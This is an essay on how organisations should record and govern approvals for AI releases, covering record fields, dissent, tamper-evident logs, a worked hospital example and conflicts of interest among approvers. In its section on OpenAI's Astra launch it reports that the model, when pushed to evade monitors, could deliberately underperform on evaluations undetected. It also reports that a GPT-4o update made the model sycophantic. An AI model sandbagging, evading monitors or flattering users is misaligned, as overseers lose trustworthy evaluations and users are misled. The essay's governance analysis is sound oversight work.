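A useful record contains much more than the legal minimum, and each field guards against a particular failure. The first field should identify the exact version of the system, so that an approval doesn't carry over to a system nobody reviewed. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* gives further training, access to new tools and more computing power per answer as examples of changes that can alter what a model does. A vendor could make all three without changing the product name, so the name alone is not precise enough. The hospital should record the model's version number, the instructions it gives the model, the tools and data the model can reach, and the safeguards that are switched on. If the vendor updates its software without notice, the hospital should ask for a fixed version before it approves anything.

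The version that staff tested may also differ from the one customers get. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI notes that its charts of Astra's hacking ability reflect the access available through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, rather than the default product. OpenAI ran another of its tests without the usual safeguards. Both choices are reasonable when the aim is to find out the worst a model can do, but an approver who doesn't know about them could misread the results. The record should describe the tested and released configurations and explain any difference.

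The record should state the scope of use just as precisely: who may use the system, for what, where, and which uses are off limits. A clear scope would have settled whether an approval for GPT-4 covered a launch in India. Organisations should not simply copy the legal definition of deployment. In California, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a form that used this definition would miss a model used only by a company's own staff.

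The evidence field should hold the evidence as it stood when the approver signed. A link to a live document opens the latest version, which may include results that arrived after the decision. A later reader may then think the approver ignored a warning or had reassuring results that did not yet exist. The preparer should save a copy of the evidence and list the tests that were still running at signing.

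Known weaknesses belong in the same field. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so it built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. An approver who saw only the perfect score would not know how much of it came from memory. It also helps to include a few examples in the record. The Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and five random drafts would give the hospital's committee a better feel for the system than an average score.

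### Who signed, and when

Each entry needs a person's name, their role and the source of their authority, such as a clause in the hospital's policy or a written delegation. This prevents the kind of dispute described in Murati's testimony, where one person reported another's consent. A temporary replacement should record who delegated the power and when the delegation ends, so that an auditor can check whether the replacement had the authority to approve the release.

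A tester's signature means something different from an approver's, so the form should print the meaning beside each name. A US rule on electronic signatures, 21 CFR 11.50, requires the meaning of each signature to be stated, and AI developers could easily do the same.

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI outputs. Before release, a reviewer should be able to say honestly, "I am responsible for this." That statement suits an approver, but it would be unfair to expect it of a tester, who may have no power to stop a release she opposes. Oregon treats a review log as optional and in many cases accepts existing steps, such as signing a document or closing a ticket, as enough. This saves pointless paperwork for a low-risk memo but is too little for the release of a whole system, because people close tickets for many reasons and a closed ticket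 does not show which one applied.

Declared interests belong in the approval record, next to the reviewer's name, with a note of what the organisation did about them. If they are listed only in a separate register, someone reading the approval may not know to look there. A reviewer with nothing to declare should write "none", since a blank could also mean that nobody asked.

An approval record needs to show when someone requested the approval and when the approver decided, including the time of day. These times can show that a request arrived only twenty minutes before a launch, or that the launch came before its approval, which someone could otherwise hide by writing only the date. It is also worth recording when the reviewer received the full evidence, because a request may be open for two weeks and still leave the reviewer one afternoon if the test report arrives on the last day.

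### Reasons, conditions and dissent

Without written reasons, a successor cannot tell whether an old approval still makes sense. A good entry names the main remaining risk, the approver's reason for accepting it, and the alternative they rejected. An entry is too vague if it would fit another release's record equally well, as "The benefits outweigh the risks" would.

Written reasons can also protect the company. Under AGORA's text of California's law, a developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Reasons recorded on the day of the decision would help a company show that its statements met those conditions. Lawyers who worry that a plaintiff could use a detailed record against the company should weigh that benefit too.

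Conditions fail when everybody assumes that somebody else is dealing with them, so each needs one named owner, a deadline, and a consequence if the owner misses it. The best consequence takes effect by default. For example, if the hospital's extra tests are not finished by the end of July, the clinic switches off the questions they concern. Without a default, whoever wants to enforce the condition has to persuade a busy clinic to give up something it already uses.

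The launch of Astra had such a condition. OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and said that access through Daybreak Blue would expand afterwards. The post gives no date, test or decision-maker for the expansion. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish those details, but its internal record should contain them, because widening access is a new deployment decision.

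The approval record needs a separate field for dissent because approvers otherwise tend to give metrics more weight. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to flatter and agree with its users. By its own account, the company had let favourable metrics outweigh its testers' doubts. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Metrics fit in a results table, and an approver can compare them with last month's. A tester's sense that something is wrong doesn't fit in that table, so it may reach the approver as a remark in a meeting or a softened sentence deep in a report.

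A separate field for dissent would have required the approver to answer the doubt in writing, which is harder than ignoring it. He might still have disagreed, and the April update might have gone out anyway. The entry should give the dissenter's name, the specific concern, what evidence would settle it, and the approver's reply. Reviewers who agree should write that they have no objection, so that silence doesn't count as consent.

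A dissent field may lead reviewers to object to every release as insurance, so that they can point to the objection if anything goes wrong. Asking what evidence would change their minds discourages this, because a reviewer who objects out of habit will struggle to answer. Junior staff, by contrast, may not dare to object. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* treats anonymous surveys as one way to find out whether people feel able to raise concerns. An anonymous objection to a particular release is less useful because the approver cannot question the objector directly, though a trusted colleague could pass questions and answers between them.

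### When an approval ends

The reasons for an approval can stop applying while the approval is still in force. The simplest protection is an expiry date, but the reasons may stop applying before then, so the record should also list events that end the approval early. Measure 7.6 of the Code offers good examples. A developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined its justification. This could be a change in the model's abilities or use, a serious incident or near miss involving the same model or a similar one, or new findings which suggest that the original assessment was wrong. If the developer itself makes such a change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

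For its most capable models on the market, a developer must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model's abilities have not changed. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says instead that it will determine every six months whether an update is necessary. It gives integrations into "OpenAI's systems" that materially increase risk as an example of a possible trigger, whereas the Code refers to AI systems in general. An organisation that copied this example as a complete list would miss a customer who connects the model to something dangerous.

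Each trigger must be an event that somebody can observe. "The system becomes unreliable" is a poor trigger because people will disagree about whether it has happened. "Nurses correct more than two wrong doses in a month" is better, if someone counts the corrections. The hospital will not hear about a near miss at another hospital unless the vendor reports it, so the contract should require the vendor to do so.

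The record should also specify what happens when the approval ends, because staff who have to work this out on the day will usually leave the system running. After a wrong dose, the clinic should immediately stop using the system for questions about medicines. If the approval has only expired, using the system for another two weeks may be harmless.

### Making later changes visible

Anyone who can edit an approval record can change it after an accident to make the decision look better. An administrator could add a condition that nobody set at the time, or delete the pharmacist's objection. Software cannot prevent every such change, but it can make most of them visible.

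*Append-only storage* lets users add entries but not change or delete old ones. Someone who finds a mistake adds a correction, and both versions remain. The protection depends on who runs the storage, because an administrator with enough access may be able to switch off this restriction or replace the whole archive.

A *cryptographic hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a file, makes such a replacement easier to detect. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different code, and with a good modern method, nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same code. If the hospital puts the hash of the test report into the record, an auditor can recalculate it years later and see whether the report has changed. The hospital must also keep the report, since nobody can rebuild a file from its hash.

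Each record's hash can also cover the one before it:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the method of calculation, and hₙ is the hash of record number *n*. If someone alters record 14, its hash changes, and so does the hash of every later record. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes. The hospital can guard against this by sending the latest hash each week to someone outside that person's control, such as the secretary of the board's committee. A rewritten log would not match the hash she already has.

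With a *trusted timestamp*, an outside service receives the file's hash, adds the time and signs both. The service doesn't need to see the file. The timestamp proves that the file existed by that time, so nobody can write it after an accident and pretend that it is older. But it doesn't prove that the file was the only record of the decision. An executive could timestamp one record approving a release and another refusing it, and later produce whichever looked better. Numbering records in a single chain makes this much harder, because both would appear in the log.

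None of these methods shows that an entry was true when it was written, or that the right person was at the keyboard when an account signed. If a manager writes "no dissent" although the pharmacist objected, the hash will only prove that nobody has changed the false entry since. The best protection against a false entry is for each person to write and sign their own part, and for everyone to get a copy of the finished record while they still remember what happened. For a small organisation, emailing that copy to all the signatories and the committee's secretary gives much of the benefit at almost no cost.

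### A complete record

The record below is for an invented release at the hospital, which wants its drafting system to answer questions about medicines. It follows the rule that the decision goes to the board's committee if the pharmacist objects in writing. Anticoagulants are drugs that reduce blood clotting, and a dosing error can cause serious bleeding.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | No. 15. Extends no. 9, which covers questions about appointments. |
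| Scope | Questions about medicines from adult patients of the north clinic. A nurse reads every draft before sending it. Patients under 18 and all other clinics are excluded. |
| System | Vendor's model 4.2, build 1187; hospital's instructions of 28 May 2026; medicines list of 1 June 2026. No access to patient files. Automatic updates are off. |
| Evidence | Test report, version 3, of 1 June 2026 (copy and hash attached). Of 400 past questions, 388 drafts were acceptable and 12 had errors, including 2 wrong doses. None of the 22 drafts about anticoagulants had an error. No tests in languages other than English. |
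| Prepared by | Ruth Bailey, patient-safety specialist. "The results are complete, and I have listed every limit I know of." Signed 2 June 2026, 09:10. |
| Challenged by | Maria Duarte, pharmacist. "I looked for faults in this evidence and have listed those I found." Signed 12 June 2026, 14:25. |
| Interests | Bailey: the vendor paid for her trip to a conference in March 2026. The compliance officer allowed her to prepare the evidence because Duarte would check the raw results. Duarte, Lang and the committee's members: none. |
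| Times | Request: 2 June, 09:10. Duarte received all the evidence: 2 June, 11:30. Referral to the committee: 12 June, 15:00. Committee's answer: 17 June, 18:15. Decision: 18 June, 16:40. Earliest start: 22 June. |
| Dissent | Duarte: "Twenty-two questions about anticoagulants are too few. The true error rate could still be about 13%. I would exclude these questions until 300 drafts have passed without an error." |
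| Oversight | The board's committee examined the objection and allowed the release on the terms of condition 1. |
| Decision and reasons | Approved by Dr Peter Lang, medical director, under section 4 of the hospital's AI policy. "I accept the remaining risk for the hospital. Patients wait two days for answers about medicines, and some stop taking them meanwhile. Nurses caught both wrong doses in the test. I considered excluding anticoagulants, but these patients also need quick answers, and a pharmacist will check every draft." |
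| Condition 1 | A pharmacist checks every draft that mentions an anticoagulant before it goes out. Owner: Maria Duarte. In place by 22 June 2026; otherwise the release does not start. |
| Condition 2 | Test 300 more questions about anticoagulants and give Duarte the raw results. Owner: Ruth Bailey. Deadline: 31 July 2026; otherwise the clinic manager switches these questions off that day. |
| End | 18 December 2026. Earlier if the vendor or hospital changes the system, a wrong dose reaches a patient, the vendor reports such a case elsewhere, or nurses correct more than two wrong doses in a month. The clinic manager keeps the count and switches off medicine questions after any of these events. |

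Duarte's objection is useful because others can check it. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent drafts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives a reasonable upper limit for the error rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is about 13% for 22 drafts and about 1% for 300, which explains the number in her objection. Lang did not dispute her calculation but disagreed about what to do in the meantime. A reader can see that the committee sided with him but required a pharmacist's check.

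The record also shows a weakness in Lang's reasons. He relied on nurses catching both wrong doses in the test, but two cases are very little evidence. Nurses who catch only half of all wrong doses would catch both a quarter of the time. Outside the anticoagulant questions, the nurses are the main safeguard, so the board's committee might well ask for a larger test. The committee could not have spotted this problem if Lang had written only that the benefits outweighed the risks.

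A record like this takes perhaps an hour to write once the review is complete, which is reasonable for a system that could harm patients. For a change such as adding a question about opening hours, a few lines would be enough to identify the change, the approver and the time, and to refer to the earlier record for everything else.

### OpenAI's public account of the Astra release

OpenAI's two posts about the release of GPT-6 Astra would fill some of these fields well. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, explained why OpenAI placed the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and what safeguards it had added. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also described its limits on access and warned users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate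 work.

The launch followed on 3 September, together with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), in which the company disclosed a finding that counts against the release. Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and in tests that pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI partly answered this concern by noting that the finding came largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. This is close to what belongs in the reasons field of a good record, because it admits a remaining risk and explains why the company went ahead.

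Neither post names the approver. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that "we believe" the safeguards minimise the risk of severe harm enough for release, but did not explain who "we" are. The posts do not confirm whether the chief executive or a designee made the decision, whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended release, or whether anyone disagreed.

The timing is also unclear. On 1 September OpenAI was still running a new wave of attacks on its own safeguards, and two days later it reported that it had carried out new rounds of such tests. The posts don't show whether the approver decided before or after seeing those results. This may not be a problem, since the last tests could have confirmed earlier ones. A record of the decision time, with a saved copy of the evidence, would show whether the approver had the last results when deciding.

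OpenAI refers readers to a longer system card for details, and it may well have a full internal record. There are good reasons to keep some of that record private, since reviewers named in public may face harassment and may soften objections that journalists will read. But a developer could publish the time of the decision, the approver's office, whether the advisory group recommended release and how many reviewers dissented, without naming any reviewers. The California and New York laws neither require nor prevent this.

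## Identifying conflicts of interest among approvers

In the hospital's record, Ruth Bailey declared a conference trip the vendor had paid for, and everyone else wrote "none". The value of those answers depends on the questions on the form. If the only question was about shares, Maria Duarte could truthfully write "none" even if her brother ran the vendor's sales team.

### Actual, potential and perceived conflicts

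A conflict of interest is *actual* when a person has an interest in the decision they are making now, as Dr Lang would if he owned shares in the vendor. His conflict would be *potential* if he owned shares in a company that hoped to sell the hospital a system one day, and it would become actual when the company made an offer. A conflict is *perceived* when a reasonable outsider would suspect an interest that the person does not have. For example, a patient might find Lang's name on an old list of the vendor's shareholders and not know that he sold his shares two years ago. A short note in the record can settle the suspicion.

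The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs may go on sale, classifies conflicts differently. It checks the outside experts on its advisory committees before each meeting. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that the FDA separates financial conflicts from "appearance issues", such as a close relationship with one of the parties. *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior* (Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues, 2017) traces the division to two legal provisions, one of which covers current financial interests. An organisation that copies these categories should not assume that appearance issues are milder, because a long friendship with the vendor's founder could sway Lang more than owning a few hundred dollars of the vendor's stock.

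Bias often does not come from a conflict of interest. Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) describes a study of people who speak at FDA drug approval hearings but do not vote. Those who disclosed a conflict were 11% more likely to recommend approval than those who did not. But 99% of patients and relatives who had experience with the drug recommended approval, while public health advocates on average did not. Some patients stood to gain from an approval, but the advocates had nothing obvious to gain from a refusal and probably weighed the evidence differently. All the speakers had chosen to attend, so the figures partly reflect who turns up.

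A useful test for a conflict of interest is whether the approver would gain from one answer even if it were wrong. Duarte had no conflict by this test when she objected to the anticoagulant questions; she simply disagreed with Lang, and she gains nothing if patients wait longer for good answers. A manager who wants a launch may be tempted to call a persistent critic conflicted, so the form should ask about approvers' interests and not their opinions of the product.

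### Declaration questions

Six kinds of interest matter most in an AI release.

| Interest | Where it would show | Question for the form |
|---|---|---|
| Equity and a coming share sale | Share and option records; the calendar of permitted sales | What shares or options do you, your partner or your dependent children hold in the developer, its suppliers or its competitors, and when can you next sell? |
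| A bonus tied to the launch | Bonus terms, team targets, promotion criteria | Does any payment, target or promotion of yours depend on whether or when this release happens? |
| Reviewing one's own work | Version history; authors of the test reports | Which parts of the system, its safeguards or the evidence did you or your team produce? |
| Reporting to someone who wants the launch | Organisation chart; names on performance reviews | Who decides your pay, promotion or reappointment, and is any of them responsible for this release? |
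| Personal ties | Rarely in company files | Is a relative, partner or close friend of yours likely to gain or lose from this decision? |
| An outside reviewer's hope of more work | Invoices, open proposals, job applications | What share of your income came from this organisation in the past year, and are you seeking a contract or job with it? |

Each question is about facts because people judge their own bias badly. The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) cites a survey in which 5% of radiation oncologists thought gifts might affect them, but a third thought gifts would affect their colleagues. In another study, 85% of the doctors interviewed said a free trip to a drug symposium would not influence their use of the drug, but their prescriptions for it nearly tripled afterwards. Most of those doctors would have answered no in good faith if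 a form had included the question "Do you have a conflict of interest?"

The question about bonuses has to mention targets because few contracts include anything called a launch bonus. For example, a team may have a quarterly goal of shipping by September, and a manager may later count meeting that goal towards promotions.

An approver's manager may also be neutral but answer to someone who is not. Although OpenAI's risk leads report to the head of safety, which sounds independent of the product teams, The Next Web reports that the company folded safety back into research in July 2026. Whoever leads research probably wants the lab's models released, so the form should list each manager above the approver, up to the first person with a target for this launch. It should also record who controls the approver's reappointment, which for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is the company's leadership.

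Money that reaches a reviewer through another organisation is easy to miss. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) write in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to committee members whose advocacy groups receive money from drug companies than to conflicts among its scientific members. An AI evaluator could have a similar indirect tie if a developer funded the nonprofit that employs her. She could truthfully report no income from the developer, and the tie would go unrecorded unless she also had to disclose who funds her employer.

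Hope of later work is the hardest interest to detect because there may be no contract or conversation to declare. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a count in which 66 of 107 physicians involved in the FDA's drug approvals received payments from drug companies, which critics call a "pay-later conflict". In another count, 15 of 55 FDA reviewers of blood and cancer drugs later took jobs or consultancies with industry. Neither figure shows that anyone expected the money when giving advice. The first is also less striking given that 94% of American physicians had some industry relationship in 2007, according to The Incidental Economist. Asking reviewers about current applications and proposals will identify the clearest cases, but not those who only hope for later work.

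### Votes on the FDA's drug committees

FDA advisory committees offer some of the best evidence on whether financial interests change judgements, because members declare their ties and then vote on the record. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter collected 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions, from 379 meetings held between 1997 and 2011. She compared members with ties only to the company seeking approval (the *sponsor*) to members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, and to members with no ties.

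The odds of voting in the sponsor's favour were 1.49 times as high for members with ties only to the sponsor as for members without ties (p = 0.03). For members with ties on both sides, the odds ratio was 1.16, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.48). The ratio was highest, at 4.97, for members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone (p = 0.005).

The Incidental Economist reports that the average member had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor, compared with 63% for members with any exclusive tie to the sponsor and 84% for these advisory board members. The odds ratio of 4.97 multiplies the odds of a favourable vote (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no), not the chance itself. A 52% chance equals odds of 1.08, and multiplying by 4.97 gives odds of about 5.4, or a chance of 84%.

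Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) also found that committee members who owned part of the sponsor, or were its paid speakers, tended to vote more favourably when they had financial ties only to that sponsor. Two earlier studies, including one the FDA commissioned in 2009, had found no significant relationship. Pham-Kanter attributes the difference to her much larger data set.

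The advisory board result is probably imprecise because it rests on few votes. About 13% of members had any tie, and 14% of the ties involved an advisory board or steering committee, which suggests that fewer than 300 of the votes came from members with such ties, and fewer still from members who sat only on the sponsor's board. A company may also invite experts onto its board because they already think well of its drugs, in which case some would have voted yes without the seat.

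*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) reached a different view. It found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval on the FDA's narrow measure of conflicts. On a broader measure, conflicted members were significantly less likely to vote for approval, and traits such as expertise explained the votes better than financial ties did. After a change in the law effectively excluded conflicted members, average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose. The evidence that exclusive ties are associated with favourable votes is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that financial ties in general bias committees towards approval is much weaker.

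An AI developer's employee who holds stock only in that company resembles the adviser with an exclusive tie, but the employee's tie is stronger because their salary and career also depend on the company. Bias is therefore at least as plausible. The 84% figure cannot be applied to employees, though, because it describes outside experts who vote on drugs but leave the final decision to the FDA.

The reassuring result about FDA advisers with multiple ties applies less well to evaluators who work for several AI developers. A drug company's competitor may lose sales if the FDA approves the drug, so an adviser with ties to both has reasons to favor approval and reasons to oppose it. But an AI evaluator's clients would probably all rather hire someone whose reports do not delay their launches, so a second client can add to the pressure on the evaluator instead of offsetting it.

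The FDA can also find people without ties. It invited about 29 committee members to each of its 17 most recent meetings on opioids up to May 2025, or roughly 490 invitations in total. GAO counted 15 recusals (a member staying out because of a conflict or appearance issue), one waiver of a financial conflict, and seven authorisations for members with appearance issues. A developer that pays its staff partly in stock may have no insider without a tie to compare with the rest. It could still compare reviewers who have large holdings with those who have small ones, or check whether reviewers' recommendations change as a permitted sale approaches.

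### Boeing's delegated certification staff

Reviewers can have a conflict of interest when they work for the company whose product they review, as some Boeing engineers did. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that an American aircraft design meets safety standards, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees were called authorized representatives. Boeing paid them, but their job was to represent the FAA's interests.

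Congress investigated this arrangement after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

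That same month, Boeing surveyed more than 520 staff in its delegation programme. Of the authorized representatives who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 31% believed they had experienced it in more than one situation. In comments, respondents attributed the pressure to heavy workloads, schedules and the "dual role" of people who were both authorized representatives and Boeing's own subject experts. This dual role matches the third row of the table above, because an expert who helps Boeing solve a problem may later have to judge the solution for the FAA.

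Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97% of the employees surveyed understood how to report undue pressure, and that competition never took priority over safety. The chief engineer said that managers were regularly trained in how to treat the representatives, and that the FAA had audited the company's follow-up and agreed with it. The 97% and the 39% can both be true, because employees can know how to report pressure and still experience it.

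The survey has limits as evidence. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and a whistleblower supplied the survey. It measured what people felt, without a comparison group at another manufacturer or among the FAA's own staff, and it did not ask whether anyone had approved something they would otherwise have refused. In its summary of the report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) refers to multiple instances in which Boeing's delegated employees failed to alert the FAA to potential problems. These failures are closer to evidence of a change in judgement, but pressure may not have caused all of them, since some employees may have missed the problem or thought it minor.

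Boeing's setting is closer to an AI developer's than the FDA's is. Like Boeing's representatives, a developer's safety reviewers are employees whose managers have launch dates, and they may review safeguards they helped design. Their position is weaker in one respect, because Boeing's representatives acted for a regulator that could withhold a certificate, whereas the members of OpenAI's advisory group advise the same leadership that wants to release the model. The 39% is a reason for each AI company to run the same survey, though it should not be treated as an estimate for those companies. Answers should be anonymous and counted separately for people who review their own team's work.

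### Staff equity at OpenAI and Anthropic

Equity is a large interest at both companies. OpenAI bought back roughly $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at an $852 billion valuation, according to unnamed sources in Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. News of the buyback came out in August 2026, after staff had sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024.

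OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, but later reports suggested that it might wait until 2027. According to the research firm PitchBook, cited by Mint, the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, preferred 2027, while Sam Altman leaned towards September 2026 at a valuation of $1 trillion. Because Altman or a designee also decides on releases, the approval record for any release that could affect the listing price should include his preferred listing date. That preference is not evidence that he hurried any model.

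Anthropic is further along. On 26 October it submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before selling shares to the American public. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company hoped to sell about $100 billion of shares and start trading as early as the week before Thanksgiving, with an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

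A listing usually comes with a *lock-up*, an agreement that insiders will not sell their shares for a fixed period. Anthropic's plan releases the shares in stages, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Non-founder directors and officers, current and former employees, and some other shareholders may together sell up to 316 million shares on the first trading day. The total rises to about 1.6 billion over four more dates within 76 days, and a further 1.7 billion can be released after the annual results. Founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, have to wait until after the first window.

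These dates are more useful in a declaration than the fact of ownership alone. If nearly every qualified insider holds shares, a box marked "owns equity" won't help readers distinguish between reviewers. Suppose two reviewers hold the same number of shares, but one may sell a third of them nine days after a planned launch and the other can't sell any for a year. Only the first would profit from a brief rise in the price. The size of the holding relative to the person's other savings also matters, though a broad band would be enough.

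Some employees have held on to their shares. The Chinese financial site 金融界, citing The Information, reports in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) that Anthropic's staff sale earlier in 2026 was smaller than the $5 billion to $6 billion investors had reportedly wanted to buy. Employees may have expected a better price after the listing. Those who kept their shares for that reason have a larger financial stake in the listing's success than colleagues who sold.

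Equity holders can also have power over the bodies that oversee releases. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If he is right, people whose wealth depends on the company could override one of its main outside checks.

### Whether a stake makes people careful

Owning company shares can make an approver more careful, but how much depends on the size of the risk and on when she can sell. Defenders of staff equity usually argue that a shareholder has more to lose from a disaster than an outsider does. An approver with most of her savings in the company has a strong reason to read the test report closely, while an outside reviewer on a fixed fee may lose little if a release goes wrong.

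Suppose she holds $4 million of stock. Launching now instead of waiting would raise its price by 3%, and the launch has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that halves the price. Her expected gain is $120,000 and her expected loss about $40,000, so her stake favours the launch. Let *g* be the proportional gain from launching, *p* the chance of a disaster, *L* the proportional fall in the price, and *f* the fraction of her shares she can sell before the disaster becomes known. Roughly, launching pays her when

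g > (1 − f) × p × L

If she cannot sell early, delay is better for her financially once the chance of disaster exceeds 6%. If she can sell half her shares early, that threshold rises to 12%. A stake therefore gives an approver a reason to be careful about likely failures that show up quickly, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong prices in its first week. It gives her much less reason to guard against an unlikely catastrophe or harm that takes years to appear.

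The calculation also leaves out harm to everyone else. Share prices cannot fall below zero, so OpenAI's owners could lose at most $852 billion at the August valuation. The severe harms that OpenAI's framework covers could exceed the company's value, and its shareholders would not bear the excess. They might not bear any of the harm if nobody could trace it to a particular model.

A stake in avoiding failure also does not help if the people who hold it do not believe the warning. Boeing stood to lose enormous sums from a crash. The House committee found that in June 2016 Boeing engineers had predicted some of the problems behind the first crash, which happened in October 2018, and that colleagues had largely dismissed their concerns or failed to address them adequately. Boeing did not slow production of the aircraft until April 2019, after the second crash.

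## Managing conflicts of interest

A stake in the company does not reliably make an approver careful, so an organisation has to act on the interests its people declare. At the hospital, the vendor had paid for Ruth Bailey's conference trip, but the compliance officer still let her prepare the evidence because Maria Duarte would check the raw results. That was a reasonable response because Bailey's interest was small and she had no vote, but it would have been a poor one if Dr Lang, who made the decision, had owned a tenth of the vendor.

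Remedies range from recording a reviewer's interest to having outsiders do the review. Stronger remedies remove more of the interest or its influence, but they require more money, cause more delay or lose more expertise. It makes sense to reserve them for releases that could do serious or irreversible harm.

### Disclosure

Declaring a conflict of interest takes a few minutes, and every other remedy depends on it because nobody can manage an interest they don't know about. But disclosure removes only the secrecy, and Bailey may still feel grateful for her trip after she declares it. Disclosure on its own can also make advice worse.

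Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore demonstrated this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked students to guess the value of jars of coins seen only briefly and from a distance. Each guesser got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Guessers earned more the closer they came to the true value. Some advisers were also paid more when the guess was accurate, but others had a conflict of interest because they were paid more when it was high. The researchers told only some of the guessers about this conflict.

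The jars held about $18 on average. Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested about $16.50, advisers with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggested about $20, and advisers with a disclosed one suggested about $24. Disclosure added roughly $4 to the exaggeration. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their average guesses in the three groups were about $14, $17 and $18. The average in the disclosure group was close to the truth, but individual guesses were further off, and guessers in that group earned the least.

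Cain and his colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to compensate if they expect others to discount their advice, and they may feel entitled to push harder once they have given fair warning. Both could apply to a product manager who opens a meeting with "I'm obviously biased, but we should ship this".

Later experiments qualify the result. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose it tended to refuse it, and their advice improved. Sah reported in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019) that disclosure can also reduce bias in professions with a strong norm of putting clients first. Disclosure therefore seems most useful for interests that people can avoid. Bailey could have declined the trip if she had known that she would have to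 declare it before the next release, but an employee who receives part of her salary in shares cannot avoid that interest.

The person who receives a disclosure can also react badly. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, since rejecting it would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. An approval process can easily copy these conditions. The compliance officer, rather than Bailey, should tell Lang about the trip, and Lang should decide when Bailey is not in the room.

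These were mostly experiments with small stakes and strangers, whereas colleagues have reputations to protect and will meet again, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in a company. But the experiments are still a good reason not to rely on a completed declaration form alone.

### Advice without a vote

An expert with a conflict of interest may know things that nobody else does. Letting her advise but not vote removes her formal power, keeps her knowledge, and requires little more than finding another voter. This is the right remedy for someone who wrote a test report, because she can explain an odd result faster than anyone else but should not judge whether her own tests were good enough.

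Taking away a conflicted person's vote can fail because they can still influence the people who vote. The advisers in the coin experiment had no power to decide, but those with conflicts still moved the guesses by several dollars. A senior manager without a vote may have even more influence on colleagues who depend on her goodwill.

Reviewers voting on a deployment should read the evidence and write down a provisional view before a colleague with a conflict of interest speaks. The colleague should then answer questions and leave before the discussion begins. Any reviewer who changes their mind after hearing the colleague should record why, so that later readers can tell whether the colleague supplied a new fact or only argued well.

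### Recusal with a named substitute

Recusal removes a person from the whole decision, including the informal part, as long as she also stops calling the people who vote. The organisation loses her expertise, however, and that loss can be serious. Cooper and Golec found that average expertise on the FDA committees fell sharply after a change in the law effectively excluded members with conflicts of interest.

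Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, recently joined the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself in his government role from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. A recusal limited to OpenAI's own models would leave part of the conflict in place, because a harsh report on a competitor's model could help OpenAI. The wider recusal has a serious drawback, since evaluating frontier models has been part of his work for the government.

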